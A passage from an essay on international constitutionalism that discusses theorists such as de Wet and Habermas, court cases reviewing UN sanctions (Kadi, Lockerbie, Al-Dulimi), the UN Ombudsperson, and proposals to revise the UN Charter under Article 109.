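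De Wet calls the substantive part the international value system. To belong to it, a norm must be positive law, meaning law that states have made, and must have a strong ethical basis. State practice must also have given it a higher standing than other international norms. De Wet mentions human rights norms in particular. A moral principle that no state has turned into law does not qualify, and neither does a customs tariff, which is law but has no special standing.

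*Jus cogens* norms, such as the ban on torture, are the clearest examples of constitutional norms in international law. Lawyers usually add obligations that a state owes to the international community as a whole, not just to the state it has injured. The Gambia relied on a similar idea in 2019 when it sued Myanmar for genocide against the Rohingya, although none of the victims were Gambian.

This makes it harder to accuse judges of inventing the values they apply. But the test works slowly, because practice takes time to accumulate, and it would provide little guidance on a new technology beyond existing general human rights. It also depends on what counts as practice. Kumm observes that lawyers increasingly identify customary law, especially on human rights, from what governments declare rather than what they do. A norm could then enter the value system because governments endorse it in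 speeches, even if those governments break it.

De Wet makes modest claims about how far the process has gone. Her earlier article, *The emergence of international and regional value systems* (2006), calls the international system fragile compared with the European one, which has its own human rights convention and court. She also accepts that states remain central to making and enforcing international law.

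### Habermas and a constitution without a world state

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas was more concerned with which institutions should protect such values. His *Does the Constitutionalization of International Law Still Have a Chance?* (2006) goes back to Immanuel Kant, who went beyond a law made only for states by proposing a cosmopolitan order in which individuals would have rights as members of a world society as well as in their own countries. But Kant could picture such an order only as a world republic, which he thought states would reject, so he settled for a voluntary league.

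Habermas thought Kant had missed the possibility of a constitution that limits and divides existing power without founding a state. *The Constitutionalization of International Law and the Legitimation Problems of a Constitution for World Society* (Habermas, 2008) sets out a system with three levels. At the top, a reformed UN would only keep the peace and protect human rights. In the middle, a few large powers and regional unions modelled on the European Union would negotiate on energy, finance, trade and the environment. States would remain at the bottom, with their own elections and armed forces.

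Habermas divided the work this way because the tasks need different kinds of support. People with little in common politically can still agree that genocide and wars of aggression are wrong, and he thought this shared moral reaction was enough to justify a world organization with a narrow remit. Sharing out the costs of a warmer climate, by contrast, requires compromises between conflicting interests, and the negotiators need a mandate from voters whom they can persuade to accept the result.

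The difficulty is that most of the middle level does not exist. The European Union is the only regional union that comes close to what Habermas wanted, and it often fails to agree on a common foreign policy. The boundary between the levels is also unclear. Habermas did not write about AI oversight in these works, and it would be hard to place in his scheme because stopping a dangerous training run resembles keeping the peace, but deciding who may train large systems is also industrial policy.

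### Where they disagree

Kumm and Habermas disagree about the carbon resolution. Kumm would let a reformed Security Council impose the cap, because emissions cross borders and no national electorate represents everyone they affect. Habermas would leave climate policy to negotiators at the middle level, because a world organization that took it over would exceed what shared moral convictions can justify. Since there are no international elections, Kumm would apply subsidiarity more strictly, while Habermas would keep whole subjects away from the world organization. Peters lists democracy only as "possibly" among the principles to apply internationally. De Wet's test includes the practice of both elected and unelected governments.

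The sharpest contrast on the ranking of norms is between de Wet and Peters. De Wet needs a hierarchy because a norm enters her value system by having a special rank. Peters distrusts rank as a way to settle conflicts between national and international law. They would probably agree about the ban on torture, because it is hard to imagine Peters allowing anything to outweigh it. They are more likely to differ over lesser rights, such as the right to property, which states have not clearly placed above other norms. Kumm prefers degrees of authority to a fixed order, so a court might owe one treaty body strong deference but need only consider the views of another. Habermas needs very few norms at the top, but they must bind the great powers too.

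De Wet gives state consent the most weight, since states create a norm's special rank through their conduct. Habermas would require states to accept the world organization's decisions on peace and human rights even without agreeing to them, but would leave everything else to negotiation. Kumm denies that a rule's legitimacy depends on the consent of every state it binds. He still values parliaments' approval of treaties, so he worries about bodies that create new obligations after that approval. In balancing norms, Peters seems to give a norm no extra weight just because a state agreed to it.

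### Whether courts should set the limits

Almost everyone accepts that power needs limits. The claim that courts should set those limits by applying human rights goes much further, and normative constitutionalists do not always argue for it separately.

Power can have other limits. An international body might need a large majority to act, or depend on its members for an annual budget. Its powers might expire unless states renew them, and members might be free to leave. Even within states, courts are only one way to limit power. Judges in New Zealand cannot strike down a statute that violates rights, but few people think power there is unlimited.

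Jeremy Waldron objects to relying on judges. In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006), he argues that reasonable people disagree about what rights require, and that courts settle such disagreements by majority vote just as parliaments do, but with far fewer voters. Kumm concedes much of this. He denies that constitutional courts merely carry out what the constitution's makers decided, because phrases such as "equality" and "due process" are too abstract for that. He regards judges as political actors in their own right, and thinks their power can be justified only by showing that they do some things better than ordinary politics does.

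The objection is stronger internationally because a national parliament can often respond to an unpopular judgment with a new law, whereas the WTO's members had hardly any way to correct their judges. Peters records the fear of a "juristocracy", in which unrepresentative international judges decide what a constitutional text means. Some critics add that the judges would apply mainly European ideas of rights.

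Human rights also don't cover many of the things that make power unfair. If the hypothetical AI organisation charged licence fees that only rich countries' companies could afford, poorer countries would have a serious complaint, but probably not one about human rights. Voting rules or a seat on the governing board would help them more than a court would.

The best reply is to apply Kumm's own test by asking what courts do better than the alternatives. Domestic courts protect people who lose in politics, and individuals nearly always lose in international politics. Voting rules and budgets protect states but do nothing for a person whose own government has given up on her or has traded her case for something it wanted more. Someone on a sanctions list, for example, has no vote in the Security Council and no opposition party to take up her cause, but if a court will hear her, she can at least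 make officials give reasons.

Judges can review the acts of international institutions without taking over policy. *How large is the world of global constitutionalism*, an editorial, suggests a standard that the European Union's court might have used in *Kadi*, its leading case on UN sanctions. Under this standard, the Union should accept the UN's authority on peace and security even when it disagrees with a decision or thinks it unjust, but it has no authority to carry out a clear violation of a human right. Kleinlein (2012), in *Between Myths and Norms*, bases his defence of constitutionalism on the presumptions and burdens of justification that courts have established. A court that works in this way can also defer to an institution once it reviews its own acts properly, as the German court did after *Solange*, and that prospect gives the institution a reason to improve.

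This reply supports a narrower claim than the one critics attack. People whom an international body singles out should be able to put their case to someone independent. That person need not always be a judge, and Peters leaves open whether a norm must be enforceable by judicial review to count as constitutional. The AI company whose run was suspended could fairly demand that someone outside the organisation check the evidence and the procedure. It would need a different argument to show that judges should decide how much computing power a company may use without a licence, and Kumm's reluctance to let courts second-guess outcomes counts against giving them that decision.

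## Judicial review of international institutions in practice

No court has a general power to review the acts of UN bodies and annul the unlawful ones. The UN is also immune from lawsuits in national courts. After peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, victims sued the UN in New York, and American judges dismissed the case because of that immunity, without considering who was to blame. A person or state that wants to challenge a UN decision usually has to do so in a case against someone else to which the decision is relevant.

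In its 1971 advisory opinion on South Africa's presence in Namibia, the International Court of Justice denied having any power of judicial review over the UN's political organs. But in the course of its reasoning, it considered South Africa's objections that the relevant UN resolutions were invalid, and rejected them.

### Lockerbie and Tadić

In December 1988 a bomb destroyed an American airliner over the Scottish town of Lockerbie and killed 270 people. Britain and the United States accused two Libyans and demanded that Libya surrender them. Libya relied on the Montreal Convention of 1971, a treaty on crimes against civil aviation, which lets a state prosecute a suspect itself instead of extraditing him. On 3 March 1992 it sued both countries at the International Court of Justice and asked for an interim order to stop them from coercing it. Hearings on that request ended on 28 March. Three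 days later, before the judges ruled, the Security Council adopted resolution 748, which required Libya to comply with the demands and imposed sanctions.

In April the Court refused the interim order by eleven votes to five. It held that the resolution appeared to bind Libya and that, under Article 103 of the Charter, the duty to obey it prevailed over any rights under the Montreal Convention. But it said it was not yet ruling definitively on the resolution's legal effect.

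The Court returned to the case in 1998, when Britain and the United States argued that the Council's resolutions had left Libya with no claim to bring. The judges rejected this argument because the binding resolutions came after Libya had filed its case and so could not make it inadmissible. They postponed the question of whether the resolutions had made the case pointless to a full hearing. Stephen Schwebel, the Court's American president, dissented because he found no support in the Charter for judicial review of the Council.

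The full hearing never took place. A Scottish court sitting in the Netherlands convicted one of the two men in 2001, and the parties dropped the case in 2003, leaving Libya without an answer after eleven years. The Court had neither claimed a power to review the Council nor ruled one out. That uncertainty may have suited the Court, since it gave the Council some reason to be careful.

The Yugoslavia tribunal could not postpone the question in this way. The Council had created the tribunal by resolution in 1993 to try war crimes. Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb and the first defendant to stand trial there, argued that the Council had no power to create it. The trial judges refused to consider this argument, but in October 1995 the Appeals Chamber decided by four votes to one that the tribunal could consider it.

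It reasoned that every court must be able to determine whether it has jurisdiction, and that a court created unlawfully would have none. The judges described this power as incidental to the case before them and said they had no general power to supervise the Council. They also rejected the suggestion that the Council is above the law, because the Charter both grants and limits its powers. The Charter authorises the Council to take "measures not involving the use of armed force", and lists measures such as trade embargoes and the breaking of diplomatic relations. The list does not mention courts, but the judges read it as a set of examples and unanimously held that the tribunal was lawful.

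The judges in *Tadić* could hardly have ruled against the Security Council without losing their own posts and halting the prosecution of war criminals. The case is therefore better evidence that a court can find a way to review the Council than that a court would rule against it. Still, the judges committed themselves to a principle that the International Court of Justice had avoided stating in *Lockerbie*, even though no clause gave them a power of review.

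### Kadi

In 1999 the Security Council set up a committee to freeze the Taliban's assets, and the Council later extended the freeze to Osama bin Laden and his associates. All fifteen Council members sit on the committee, which decides by consensus. In 2001 a government could propose adding someone by circulating the name to the committee's members. If none of them objected within about two days, every UN member state had to freeze that person's money.

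The committee listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman with assets in Europe, on 17 October 2001. Two days later the European Community, the legal core of what is now the European Union, issued a regulation freezing his assets. In November it issued a similar regulation against Al Barakaat, a foundation based in Sweden. The case note *European Court of Justice, Yassin Abdullah Kadi and Al Barakaat International Foundation* (2009) gives the dates of the regulations. Nobody had shown Kadi any evidence or given him a chance to reply. He denied any link to terrorism and went to court.

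In September 2005 the Court of First Instance, the lower of the Community's two main courts, ruled against him. It relied on Article 103 and the duty of UN members to carry out the Security Council's decisions. The Community was not a UN member, but its member states were, and they could not escape their Charter duties by transferring powers to it. Because the Community had no discretion in copying the UN list, testing its regulation against European rights would have meant indirectly testing the Security Council's resolution. The judges held that they had no authority to do that, except to check the resolution against *jus cogens*, which they thought bound even the Security Council.

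It was a remarkable claim for a regional court, and it went further than anything in *Lockerbie*. But it did not help Kadi, because *jus cogens* protects people only against the worst abuses. The court found that the freeze was not an arbitrary seizure of his property, because it was temporary in principle and he could apply for money for food, rent and medicine. It accepted that he had no court to turn to, but found that this did not violate *jus cogens* either.

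On appeal, the European Court of Justice (2008) rejected this approach. It ruled that European judges could review any Community measure that gave effect to a Security Council resolution, and that this one breached Kadi's fundamental rights. He had received no reasons for the freeze, so he could not defend himself and no court could check whether the freeze was justified. For the same reason, the restriction on his property was unlawful. The judges accepted that the authorities could not warn him before freezing his accounts, because he might have moved the money, but held that the authorities had to give him reasons afterwards.

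The court annulled a European regulation and left the UN resolution untouched. Similarly, when a national court strikes down a statute that implements a treaty, the treaty still binds the state. The court therefore said that its judgment did not challenge the resolution's primacy in international law. That was true, but a European government that unfroze Kadi's accounts would still have violated its duties under the UN Charter.

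To avoid an immediate conflict, the court kept the freeze in force for up to three months. Agence Europe's *Council must explain grounds for inclusions on list of persons and organisations* (2008) described this as a deadline for the EU's governments to explain their reasons. They had few reasons to give, because any evidence belonged to the governments that had supported the listing. The European Commission obtained a short summary of reasons from the UN committee, sent it to Kadi, considered his reply and listed him again in November 2008.

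Kadi sued again, and in September 2010 the lower court annulled the new measure too. It found that his right to be heard had been respected only formally, because he was given a few general allegations to answer but no evidence. The Commission, the Council of the EU and the United Kingdom appealed. While the appeals were pending, Kadi applied to the UN's new Ombudsperson, and on 5 October 2012 the sanctions committee removed him from the list.

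The Court of Justice dismissed the appeals anyway, in July 2013. It held that judges must check whether at least one of the reasons for a listing is specific enough to answer and supported by evidence. If a government considers the evidence too sensitive to show to the listed person, the judges can examine it and decide how much weight it deserves, but they cannot simply trust the government. Several of the allegations against Kadi were specific enough, but the authorities had produced no evidence for any of them.

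### Strasbourg and equivalent protection

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg is separate from the EU. It can apply the European Convention on Human Rights to states, but not to the UN or, so far, the EU. It therefore has to decide how far a state is responsible when it carries out UN or EU decisions.

The European Court of Human Rights gave its main answer in *Bosphorus v Ireland* in June 2005. Bosphorus, a Turkish charter airline, had leased aircraft from Yugoslavia's national airline. In 1993 Irish officials impounded one of them during maintenance in Dublin, under a European regulation that implemented UN sanctions against Yugoslavia. The European Court of Justice confirmed in 1996 that the regulation covered the aircraft, so Ireland had been legally obliged to impound it.

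Under its doctrine of *equivalent protection*, the Strasbourg court presumes that a state has respected the Convention if it did no more than carry out the binding decisions of an international organisation that protects rights in a comparable way. The doctrine is a compromise. Full review of every such act might force states to choose between the Convention and their membership of international organisations, but without any review a state could escape its human rights duties by handing powers to an organisation. An applicant can rebut the presumption by showing that protection in the particular case was "manifestly deficient", but Bosphorus could not show this and lost its case.

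The doctrine resembles the German court's approach in *Solange* but leaves more room for individual cases. It does not apply where the state has discretion. In *Michaud v France* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights also refused to apply it because the French judges had not asked the European Court of Justice about the rights in question, so the EU's own system for protecting rights had not been fully used.

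The UN would have had trouble meeting this standard in 2005, when it had no independent procedure for people to challenge their place on its sanctions lists. The Strasbourg court has never ruled on whether the UN meets the standard, because it has decided the UN cases on other grounds.

Youssef Nada, an elderly businessman with Italian and Egyptian nationality, lived in Campione d'Italia, an Italian enclave of less than two square kilometres surrounded by Switzerland. In November 2001 the UN placed him under sanctions that included a travel ban. Because Switzerland would not let him cross its territory, he was practically confined to the enclave for about six years and could not visit doctors or relatives outside it. Swiss prosecutors closed their investigation in 2005 without finding grounds for a charge, but he remained on the sanctions list until 2009. In *Nada v Switzerland* (2012), the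 European Court of Human Rights found that Switzerland had some latitude in how it applied the ban and had not done enough to adapt it to his situation. The court held that Switzerland had violated his right to private and family life and had given him no effective way to complain. Since the judges thought Switzerland could have done more without disobeying the Security Council, they did not have to decide whether its duty to the Council prevailed over its human rights duties.

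The European Court of Human Rights used a similar technique in *Al-Dulimi v Switzerland*. In 2003 the UN Security Council ordered states to freeze the assets of senior officials of Saddam Hussein's government and transfer them to a fund for Iraq. A sanctions committee listed Khalaf al-Dulimi and a company he ran, describing him as a former finance official of the Iraqi intelligence services. Swiss courts refused to examine whether he belonged on the list. In 2013 a chamber of the Strasbourg court decided, by four votes to three, that the UN's procedure did not offer equivalent protection and that Switzerland had violated his right to a court.

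The Grand Chamber, which rehears the most important cases, agreed in 2016 that there was a violation but avoided the question of equivalence. It presumed that the Council does not intend states to violate human rights unless it clearly says so. Since the resolution had not expressly ruled out judicial scrutiny, the Swiss courts could and should have made sure the listing was not arbitrary before allowing the state to confiscate the assets.

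This preserves the appearance of harmony, but it fits poorly with a resolution that ordered states to act without delay, and it only postpones the conflict. If a Swiss judge had found the listing arbitrary, Switzerland would have had to withhold the money from the fund or ignore its own court. The Court of Justice in *Kadi* was more open about its choice. The advantage of the Strasbourg approach is that national judges have less to do, since they need only look for arbitrariness and can leave most of the evidence to the UN.

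### The Ombudsperson

The Security Council created the Office of the Ombudsperson in December 2009. The Charity & Security Network notes that this was a response to complaints about the lack of due process. The office receives requests from people and organisations that want to be removed from the list on which Kadi appeared, now called the ISIL and Al-Qaida list. At first it could only gather information and present arguments to the committee, where a single member could still keep a name on the list by objecting.

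Resolution 1989 of June 2011 reversed that default. When the Ombudsperson recommends removing a name, the name comes off the list 60 days after the committee finishes considering the case, unless all fifteen members agree to keep it. If they are divided, any member can refer the matter to the Security Council, which has 60 days to decide. When the Ombudsperson recommends keeping a name, it stays on the list. The committee never voted unanimously against a recommended removal, and no member referred one to the Council, during the term of the first Ombudsperson, the Canadian judge Kimberly Prost, who served until 2015.

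The office first collects information from governments, normally for four months. It then has two months to question the petitioner and write a report for the committee. It can extend each period by two months. In practice cases take longer, because the committee needs translations and a meeting. Yassine Chekkouri's petition reached the committee in June 2023, according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024). The Ombudsperson submitted his report the following April and presented it in June. The committee removed Chekkouri from the list in August 2024, fourteen months after receiving his petition. The final stage is shorter for refusals. In three recent cases, the committee decided to keep the name on the list the same day the Ombudsperson presented his report.

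The Ombudsperson considers only whether there is now a reasonable and credible basis for keeping a person on the list, not whether the committee was right to list them originally. A national court's verdict on the same facts does not bind him. This standard helps people who have left a terrorist group, since they can admit their past and still succeed. But someone who should never have been listed gets only removal, with no ruling that the original decision was wrong and no compensation.

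The procedure has improved in some respects. Since June 2024 petitioners have received the Ombudsperson's full report, with security-sensitive passages removed, instead of a summary. By then 22 states or other authorities had standing arrangements to share classified information with the office. Other states do not reply to the office, and the Ombudsperson counted seven of these in the two cases he completed between March and September 2024.

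The UN Office of the Ombudsperson publishes running totals in its 2018, 2021 and 2024 reports and in its *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur* (2025).

| Total up to | Requests decided | Granted | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | 74 | 57 | 17 |
| December 2021 | 88 | 65 | 23 |
| September 2024 | 102 | 71 | 31 |
| March 2025 | 105 | 72 | 33 |

About two-thirds of all decided requests have succeeded, freeing 67 people and 28 organisations from the sanctions. This is a high rate for a procedure that begins and ends with decisions by governments, but it fell from 77 percent of the cases decided up to August 2018 to 48 percent (15 of 31) of those decided after that. The strongest cases may have come first, since many people had been on the list for years when the office opened. The reports remain confidential even after a delisting, so outsiders cannot check whether the Ombudsperson or the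 governments have become stricter.

Few people use the procedure. The office had accepted only 112 petitions by March 2025, and the Ombudsperson suspected that many people on the list did not know the procedure existed.

Richard Malanjum, a former Chief Justice of Malaysia, was also unhappy about his independence. He held the post as a consultant to the UN Secretariat, on a contract that depended on the approval of its budget. In 2024 he complained that earlier reforms had not solved the structural problem, and he had to remind governments not to try to influence him. During the UN's cash crisis he had to postpone a trip to interview a petitioner because the Secretariat told him there was no money for it. In March 2025 he gave notice that he would resign in October. It would be hard to call someone in his position a judge, but he would still make it harder for a government to keep a name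 on the list without a convincing case.

### The lists it does not cover

In June 2011, the Security Council split the list (UN Security Council, 2024) and moved people associated with the Taliban to a separate one outside the Ombudsperson's mandate. This reduced the number of people who could turn to the Ombudsperson, whose powers the Council strengthened on the same day.

In May 2025 the UN Security Council's website listed thirteen other sanctions committees, including those for North Korea, Libya, Yemen and Haiti. People on their sanctions lists can apply to a "focal point", a small office that the Council created in 2006 to pass delisting requests to governments. In July 2024 the Council allowed it to collect more information and speak to petitioners, but its work does not lead to a recommendation that takes effect by default.

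Even on the Ombudsperson's own list, the most important names come off through diplomacy. On 27 February 2026 the sanctions committee removed Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Islamist group that led the overthrow of Syria's government in 2024 (UN Security Council, *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry*). The deleted entry still described the group as aligned with Al-Qaida. Massoud (2026), in *UN Security Council removes Jabhat Al Nusra and HTS from sanctions list*, reports that the United States had pushed for the removal to help Syria's new authorities govern and attract money for reconstruction. China held out at first, which one analyst attributed to its wish for influence over how Syria treats Uighur militants. The group's former leader, Ahmad al-Shara, had come off the list in November 2025, when he was already president of Syria. There may have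 been good reasons to lift the sanctions, but an ordinary petitioner has no comparable way to interest the United States or China in his case.

### How much the courts changed

The order of events suggests that litigation influenced the Council's reforms. In December 2006, while Kadi's appeal was pending, the Council created the focal point. In June 2008 it told the committee to publish summaries of its reasons. The European judgment in Kadi's favour came that September, and the Council created the Ombudsperson's office fifteen months later. The lower court also ruled for Kadi in September 2010, and in June 2011 the Council adopted the rule that gave the Ombudsperson's recommendations real force.

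Other courts also ruled against governments that enforced the list. In 2009 a Canadian judge compared a man on the list, Abousfian Abdelrazik, to Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, and ordered Canada to bring him home from Sudan. In January 2010 the UK Supreme Court struck down part of the order that put the list into British law, because ministers had denied people access to the courts without clear authority from Parliament. A group of governments including Switzerland was also lobbying in New York for fairer procedures. These governments might have achieved something without the judges, but the permanent members probably would not have given up their individual control over delistings if they had not feared that Europe would stop enforcing the list.

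The applicant in *Al-Dulimi*, which concerned the Iraq list, won by fifteen votes to two, but people on that list still had no access to the Ombudsperson when the office's mandate was last renewed, in June 2024. The list still exists, and its committee removed an entry on 5 October 2026, according to the UN Security Council. One likely reason for the difference from *Kadi* is that *Kadi* threatened the enforcement of an active counterterrorism programme across the whole EU, while *Al-Dulimi* required one country to add a check before confiscating the assets of a fallen government. If so, the size of the market a judgment covers matters at least as much as its reasoning.

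The Council also got little in return for its reforms. Unlike the German judges after *Solange*, the Court of Justice continued to insist on full review, and it decided in 2013 that the Ombudsperson still did not provide effective judicial protection. The Court's objection had merit, since the Ombudsperson could only make recommendations and the petitioner could not see all the evidence. But an institution has less reason to improve if it cannot expect some deference in exchange. A government that opposed extending the procedure to the other lists could now argue that doing so would not prevent review by European courts.

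### The danger of a fragmented UN

The best argument against this kind of review is that it lets each court decide which UN decisions its own country will follow. Sanctions depend on uniform enforcement, because a person whose accounts are frozen in 192 countries can still do business through the one that leaves them open. The judges who ruled against Kadi in 2005 avoided that risk by following Article 103 of the UN Charter, even though the result was harsh.

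Other courts can claim the same power to disobey international law for purposes other than defending human rights, even if European judges trust themselves to use it only for that. In July 2015 Russia's Constitutional Court held that Russia need not carry out judgments of the European Court of Human Rights that conflict with its constitution, citing decisions of the German and Italian constitutional courts in support. Those courts had resisted international law to protect rights, whereas the Russian ruling made it easier to ignore a court that protected them.

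Gráinne de Búrca, a scholar of European law, criticized the Court of Justice's reasoning in *Kadi* in a 2010 article. The court treated the European legal order as separate from the UN's and relied on its own constitutional values, when it could have drawn on the right to a fair hearing in international law. A judgment based on international law would have set out what the Security Council owed to everyone, and courts outside Europe could have followed it more easily. Pluralists such as Nico Krisch look more favourably on separate legal orders that check each other. *Why a new journal on global constitutionalism?*, by the editors of *Global Constitutionalism*, presents the judgment both as a challenge to the Security Council's final authority and as a step in the constitutionalization of the global system.

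De Búrca's objection is persuasive, but it concerns the court's reasoning more than the outcome. Kadi's case gives less support to the broader fear of fragmentation. The EU kept his money frozen for as long as the UN listed him. The Commission relisted him in 2008 before the three months the court had allowed ran out, and the 2010 ruling could not take effect until the court had decided the appeals. The judges put pressure on the Security Council for four years without causing a breach of the UN Charter, though they could not have done so indefinitely.

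States may disobey an international institution even when no court has reviewed its decisions. In June 1998, while *Lockerbie* was still undecided, the Organization of African Unity announced, without any court's authorisation, that its members would stop observing the UN's sanctions against Libya that September unless Britain and the United States accepted a trial in a neutral country. In August the two governments agreed to hold the trial in the Netherlands.

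## Proposals for a written world constitution

Supporters of the global-text variant think the world needs a single written constitution. Some believe the UN Charter already is one, however much it needs revising, while others have drafted new documents. A world constitution could specify who may review the Security Council's decisions. The UN Charter has no such clause, which is partly why Libya and Kadi spent years in court.

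### The Charter as a constitution

The German international lawyer Bardo Fassbender made the best-known case for treating the UN Charter as a constitution. In *The United Nations Charter as Constitution of the International Community* (1998), he accepts that the Charter began as an ordinary treaty but argues that fifty years of practice strengthened a constitutional tendency it had from the start, so that lawyers must now call it the constitution of the international community.

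He compares the Charter with an "ideal type", the sociologist Max Weber's term for a model that combines the typical features of something in a purer form than any real example. An ideal constitution comes out of a founding moment, sets up organs of government, defines who is a member, ranks above other law and is meant to last. The Charter fits this model fairly well. Its founding moment was the San Francisco conference of 1945. It divides tasks among its organs, has rules for admitting and expelling states, and puts its obligations above those of other treaties. It has no expiry date and no clause on withdrawal. Indonesia announced in January 1965 that it was leaving, then returned the next year. The UN treated the episode as a pause in cooperation and did not make Indonesia reapply.

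The amendment rule may be the best evidence for his thesis. Under general treaty law, an amendment binds only the states that accept it, but a Charter amendment binds every member once enough members have ratified it, including those that voted against it. The United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27 and 61 of the Charter* lists only 107 parties to the 1963 amendments, and the United Nations lists 92 for a later amendment to Article 109, but both changes bind all 193 members. These figures overstate the rule's effect, because most of the unlisted states joined later and accepted the Charter as it then stood.

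Fassbender also holds that the Charter is the constitution of all subjects of international law, not only of UN members. On his view, it bound Switzerland even before Switzerland joined the UN in 2002. Many treaty lawyers would disagree, because a treaty normally cannot impose duties on a state that has not joined it. The question matters less now than when he wrote, because nearly every state is a UN member.

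The main objection is that the Charter leaves too much out. It sets up no real legislature, and states can choose whether to accept the jurisdiction of its court. According to Perfil, an Argentine newspaper, 75 of 193 states have accepted it in general. Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council to have done so. No organ has clear authority to stop the Council if it exceeds its powers.

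Objections based on an ideal type are open to reply, because no real constitution matches it completely. Britain has no single constitutional text, and its courts cannot annul an Act of Parliament, but few people would deny that it has a constitution. This example answers the complaints about the legislature and the courts, but it answers the one about the Council less well. British voters can remove a government that abuses its majority in Parliament, while nobody can remove a permanent member from the Council. The Charter has a good claim to be a constitution if that means just the highest set of rules about rules, but not if a constitution must also control those with the most power.

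Fassbender's thesis also fits poorly with the wish for a single document. The Charter contains no bill of rights, so he treats major human rights treaties as something like by-laws that supplement it. This is sensible, but anyone who wants to know what the world's constitution requires still has to read several texts and decide which of them belong to it.

### How states can revise it

Supporters who concede these gaps usually want to amend the Charter. Article 108, one of the two articles on amendment in the United Nations' *Chapter XVIII*, allows the General Assembly to adopt an amendment by a two-thirds vote of its members. It takes effect when two-thirds of all UN members have ratified it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council.

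Article 109 provides for a general conference to review the whole Charter. Two-thirds of the Assembly's members and any nine members of the Council can call one. Each state has one vote at the conference, which can recommend changes by a two-thirds majority, and these changes then need the same ratifications as ordinary amendments. With 193 members, 129 states would have to vote for a conference and 129 would have to ratify its results. A permanent member cannot veto the decision to hold a conference, but it can block any recommended change by not ratifying it.

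States have amended the Charter only three times. The United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109* gives the details:

- In December 1963 the Assembly enlarged the Security Council from eleven members to fifteen and raised the majority it needs from seven votes to nine. It also enlarged the Economic and Social Council from eighteen members to 27. These changes took effect in August 1965.
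- In December 1965 it adjusted Article 109 to match, so that nine Council members rather than seven must support a review conference. This took effect in June 1968.
- In December 1971 it doubled the Economic and Social Council to 54 members, with effect from September 1973.

The first of these is the most encouraging for reformers. Ryan (2026), in *Reviewing the UN Charter*, recalls that France and the Soviet Union voted against the 1963 amendments and that Britain and the United States abstained, yet all the permanent members ratified them in under two years. He suggests that decolonisation changed their calculation by bringing so many new states into the UN. But the permanent members gave up hardly any power because, as he also points out, enlarging the Council left the veto unchanged.

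Since 1973, even uncontroversial corrections to the UN Charter have failed. The Charter still has clauses on "enemy states", which allowed measures against countries that had fought the Allies in the Second World War. In 2005 the General Assembly resolved to delete them, but no amendment has followed. In September 2026 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, asked the Assembly to remove them. According to Hindustan Times' *Japan's Leader Calls on U.N. to Drop 'Enemy State' Label*, China has claimed that the clauses let countries take military action against Japan without UN authorisation, and Russia has used them to dispute Japan's claim to the southern Kuril Islands. The clauses are now useful to both governments, which can block their removal.

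### The conference that never met

Article 109 was a compromise over the veto. At San Francisco many smaller states objected to the permanent members' privileges, and the promise of a later review helped persuade them to sign. In *Momentum, Finally, to Change the UN Charter* (2026), Justin Haner, a political scientist who supports a conference, quotes the American delegate John Foster Dulles making this point. The drafters also made a conference easier to call at the Assembly's tenth annual session, in 1955. If none had met before then, a simple majority of the Assembly and any seven Council members could call one.

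They used this opportunity in part. On 21 November 1955 the Assembly decided that a conference should take place "at an appropriate time". The United Nations records the vote as 43 in favour and six against, with nine abstentions. On 16 December the Security Council agreed in *Resolution 110 (1955)*, by nine votes to one with one abstention. The Soviet Union voted against but could not block the decision, because any seven votes were enough.

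The resolution set no date. Bellion-Jourdan (2026), in *Negotiation Process-Design Is Key for Article 109 UN Charter Review*, describes the resolution's wording as a diplomatic way of saying that states did not agree to go ahead. The Assembly appointed a committee to find a time and place, and asked it to wait for "auspicious international circumstances". The committee repeatedly reported that the time had not come, and the Assembly agreed each time. The United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Arrangements for a Conference* (1967) shows that the committee was still meeting twelve years later, though it stopped soon afterwards.

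Ryan takes 1955 as proof that a permanent member cannot stop the others from calling a conference. This is true but not very reassuring, because the resolution passed despite Soviet opposition and the conference still did not happen. Presumably few governments saw the point of spending years negotiating a text that Moscow would refuse to ratify. Bellion-Jourdan, who advises diplomats on negotiation, thinks that people concentrated too much on the veto and the Cold War, and that a better-designed process could help next time. Perhaps it could, if distrust between governments is a bigger obstacle than disagreement, but many of them had wanted a review because of the veto.

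### The Article 109 Coalition

A campaign to hold the conference after all grew out of a meeting of civil society groups in Nairobi in 2024. It launched at the UN in September 2025 under the name Article 109 (Global Challenges Foundation, *Article 109 Coalition launches at UNGA*, 2025). Democracy Without Borders, a member, counted more than 40 organisations in the network at the time, including Oxfam International. The Global Governance Forum's *Article 109, for a renewed UN Charter* sets out a timetable in which the General Assembly votes for a conference in 2027 and the conference begins in 2030.

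Several governments have taken up the idea. The leaders of Brazil, India and South Africa called for a review conference in November 2024. Haner reports that Kazakhstan and The Gambia endorsed one in September 2025 and that Romania called for Article 109 to be used in 2026. Kyrgyzstan's president told his diplomats to start considering amendments, and Takaichi told the Assembly that the Charter "should also be reviewed". The Club de Madrid, a group of more than 100 former presidents and prime ministers, also recommended a conference in a policy brief on global public goods, according to the Article 109 Coalition's *Former world leaders call for invoking Article 109 in Madrid* (2026).

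These statements commit governments to different things. Haner also cites 148 countries that called for UN reform in September 2025, but a government that wants reform may mean a Security Council seat for itself or a smaller UN budget. He names only six that have specifically asked for or endorsed a conference, and the campaign needs 129. Heba Aly, the Coalition's director, told CIVICUS Lens in *A new world order is going to emerge* (2026) that the target was "very much within reach". That seems optimistic for 2027, although the votes could come quickly if a large regional group supported a conference.

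A conference might also do harm, and some governments fear that it would reopen what states have agreed on human rights and gender equality. Aly replies that attempts in the Assembly to weaken such commitments have not won the two-thirds majority that a Charter amendment would need. But those votes were on separate resolutions, and delegates at a conference would trade concessions on one subject for gains on another, so past votes may be a poor guide. The requirement that all five permanent members ratify any amendment is a better safeguard, though it also makes good amendments harder to pass. The conference could still issue a declaration that weakened human rights without amending the Charter.

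Ryan wants a conference even though he thinks the prospect of amending the Charter is bleak. The wider membership could state its demands in a formal setting, and the permanent members would have to answer in public. Governments could also agree on how to apply existing clauses such as Article 27(3), which requires a Council member to abstain from certain votes on a dispute to which it is a party. States rarely apply this rule. Ryan's case for holding a conference is reasonable, but it gives weak support to a world constitution because the benefits he expects do not depend on changing the text.

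### Drafts of a new text

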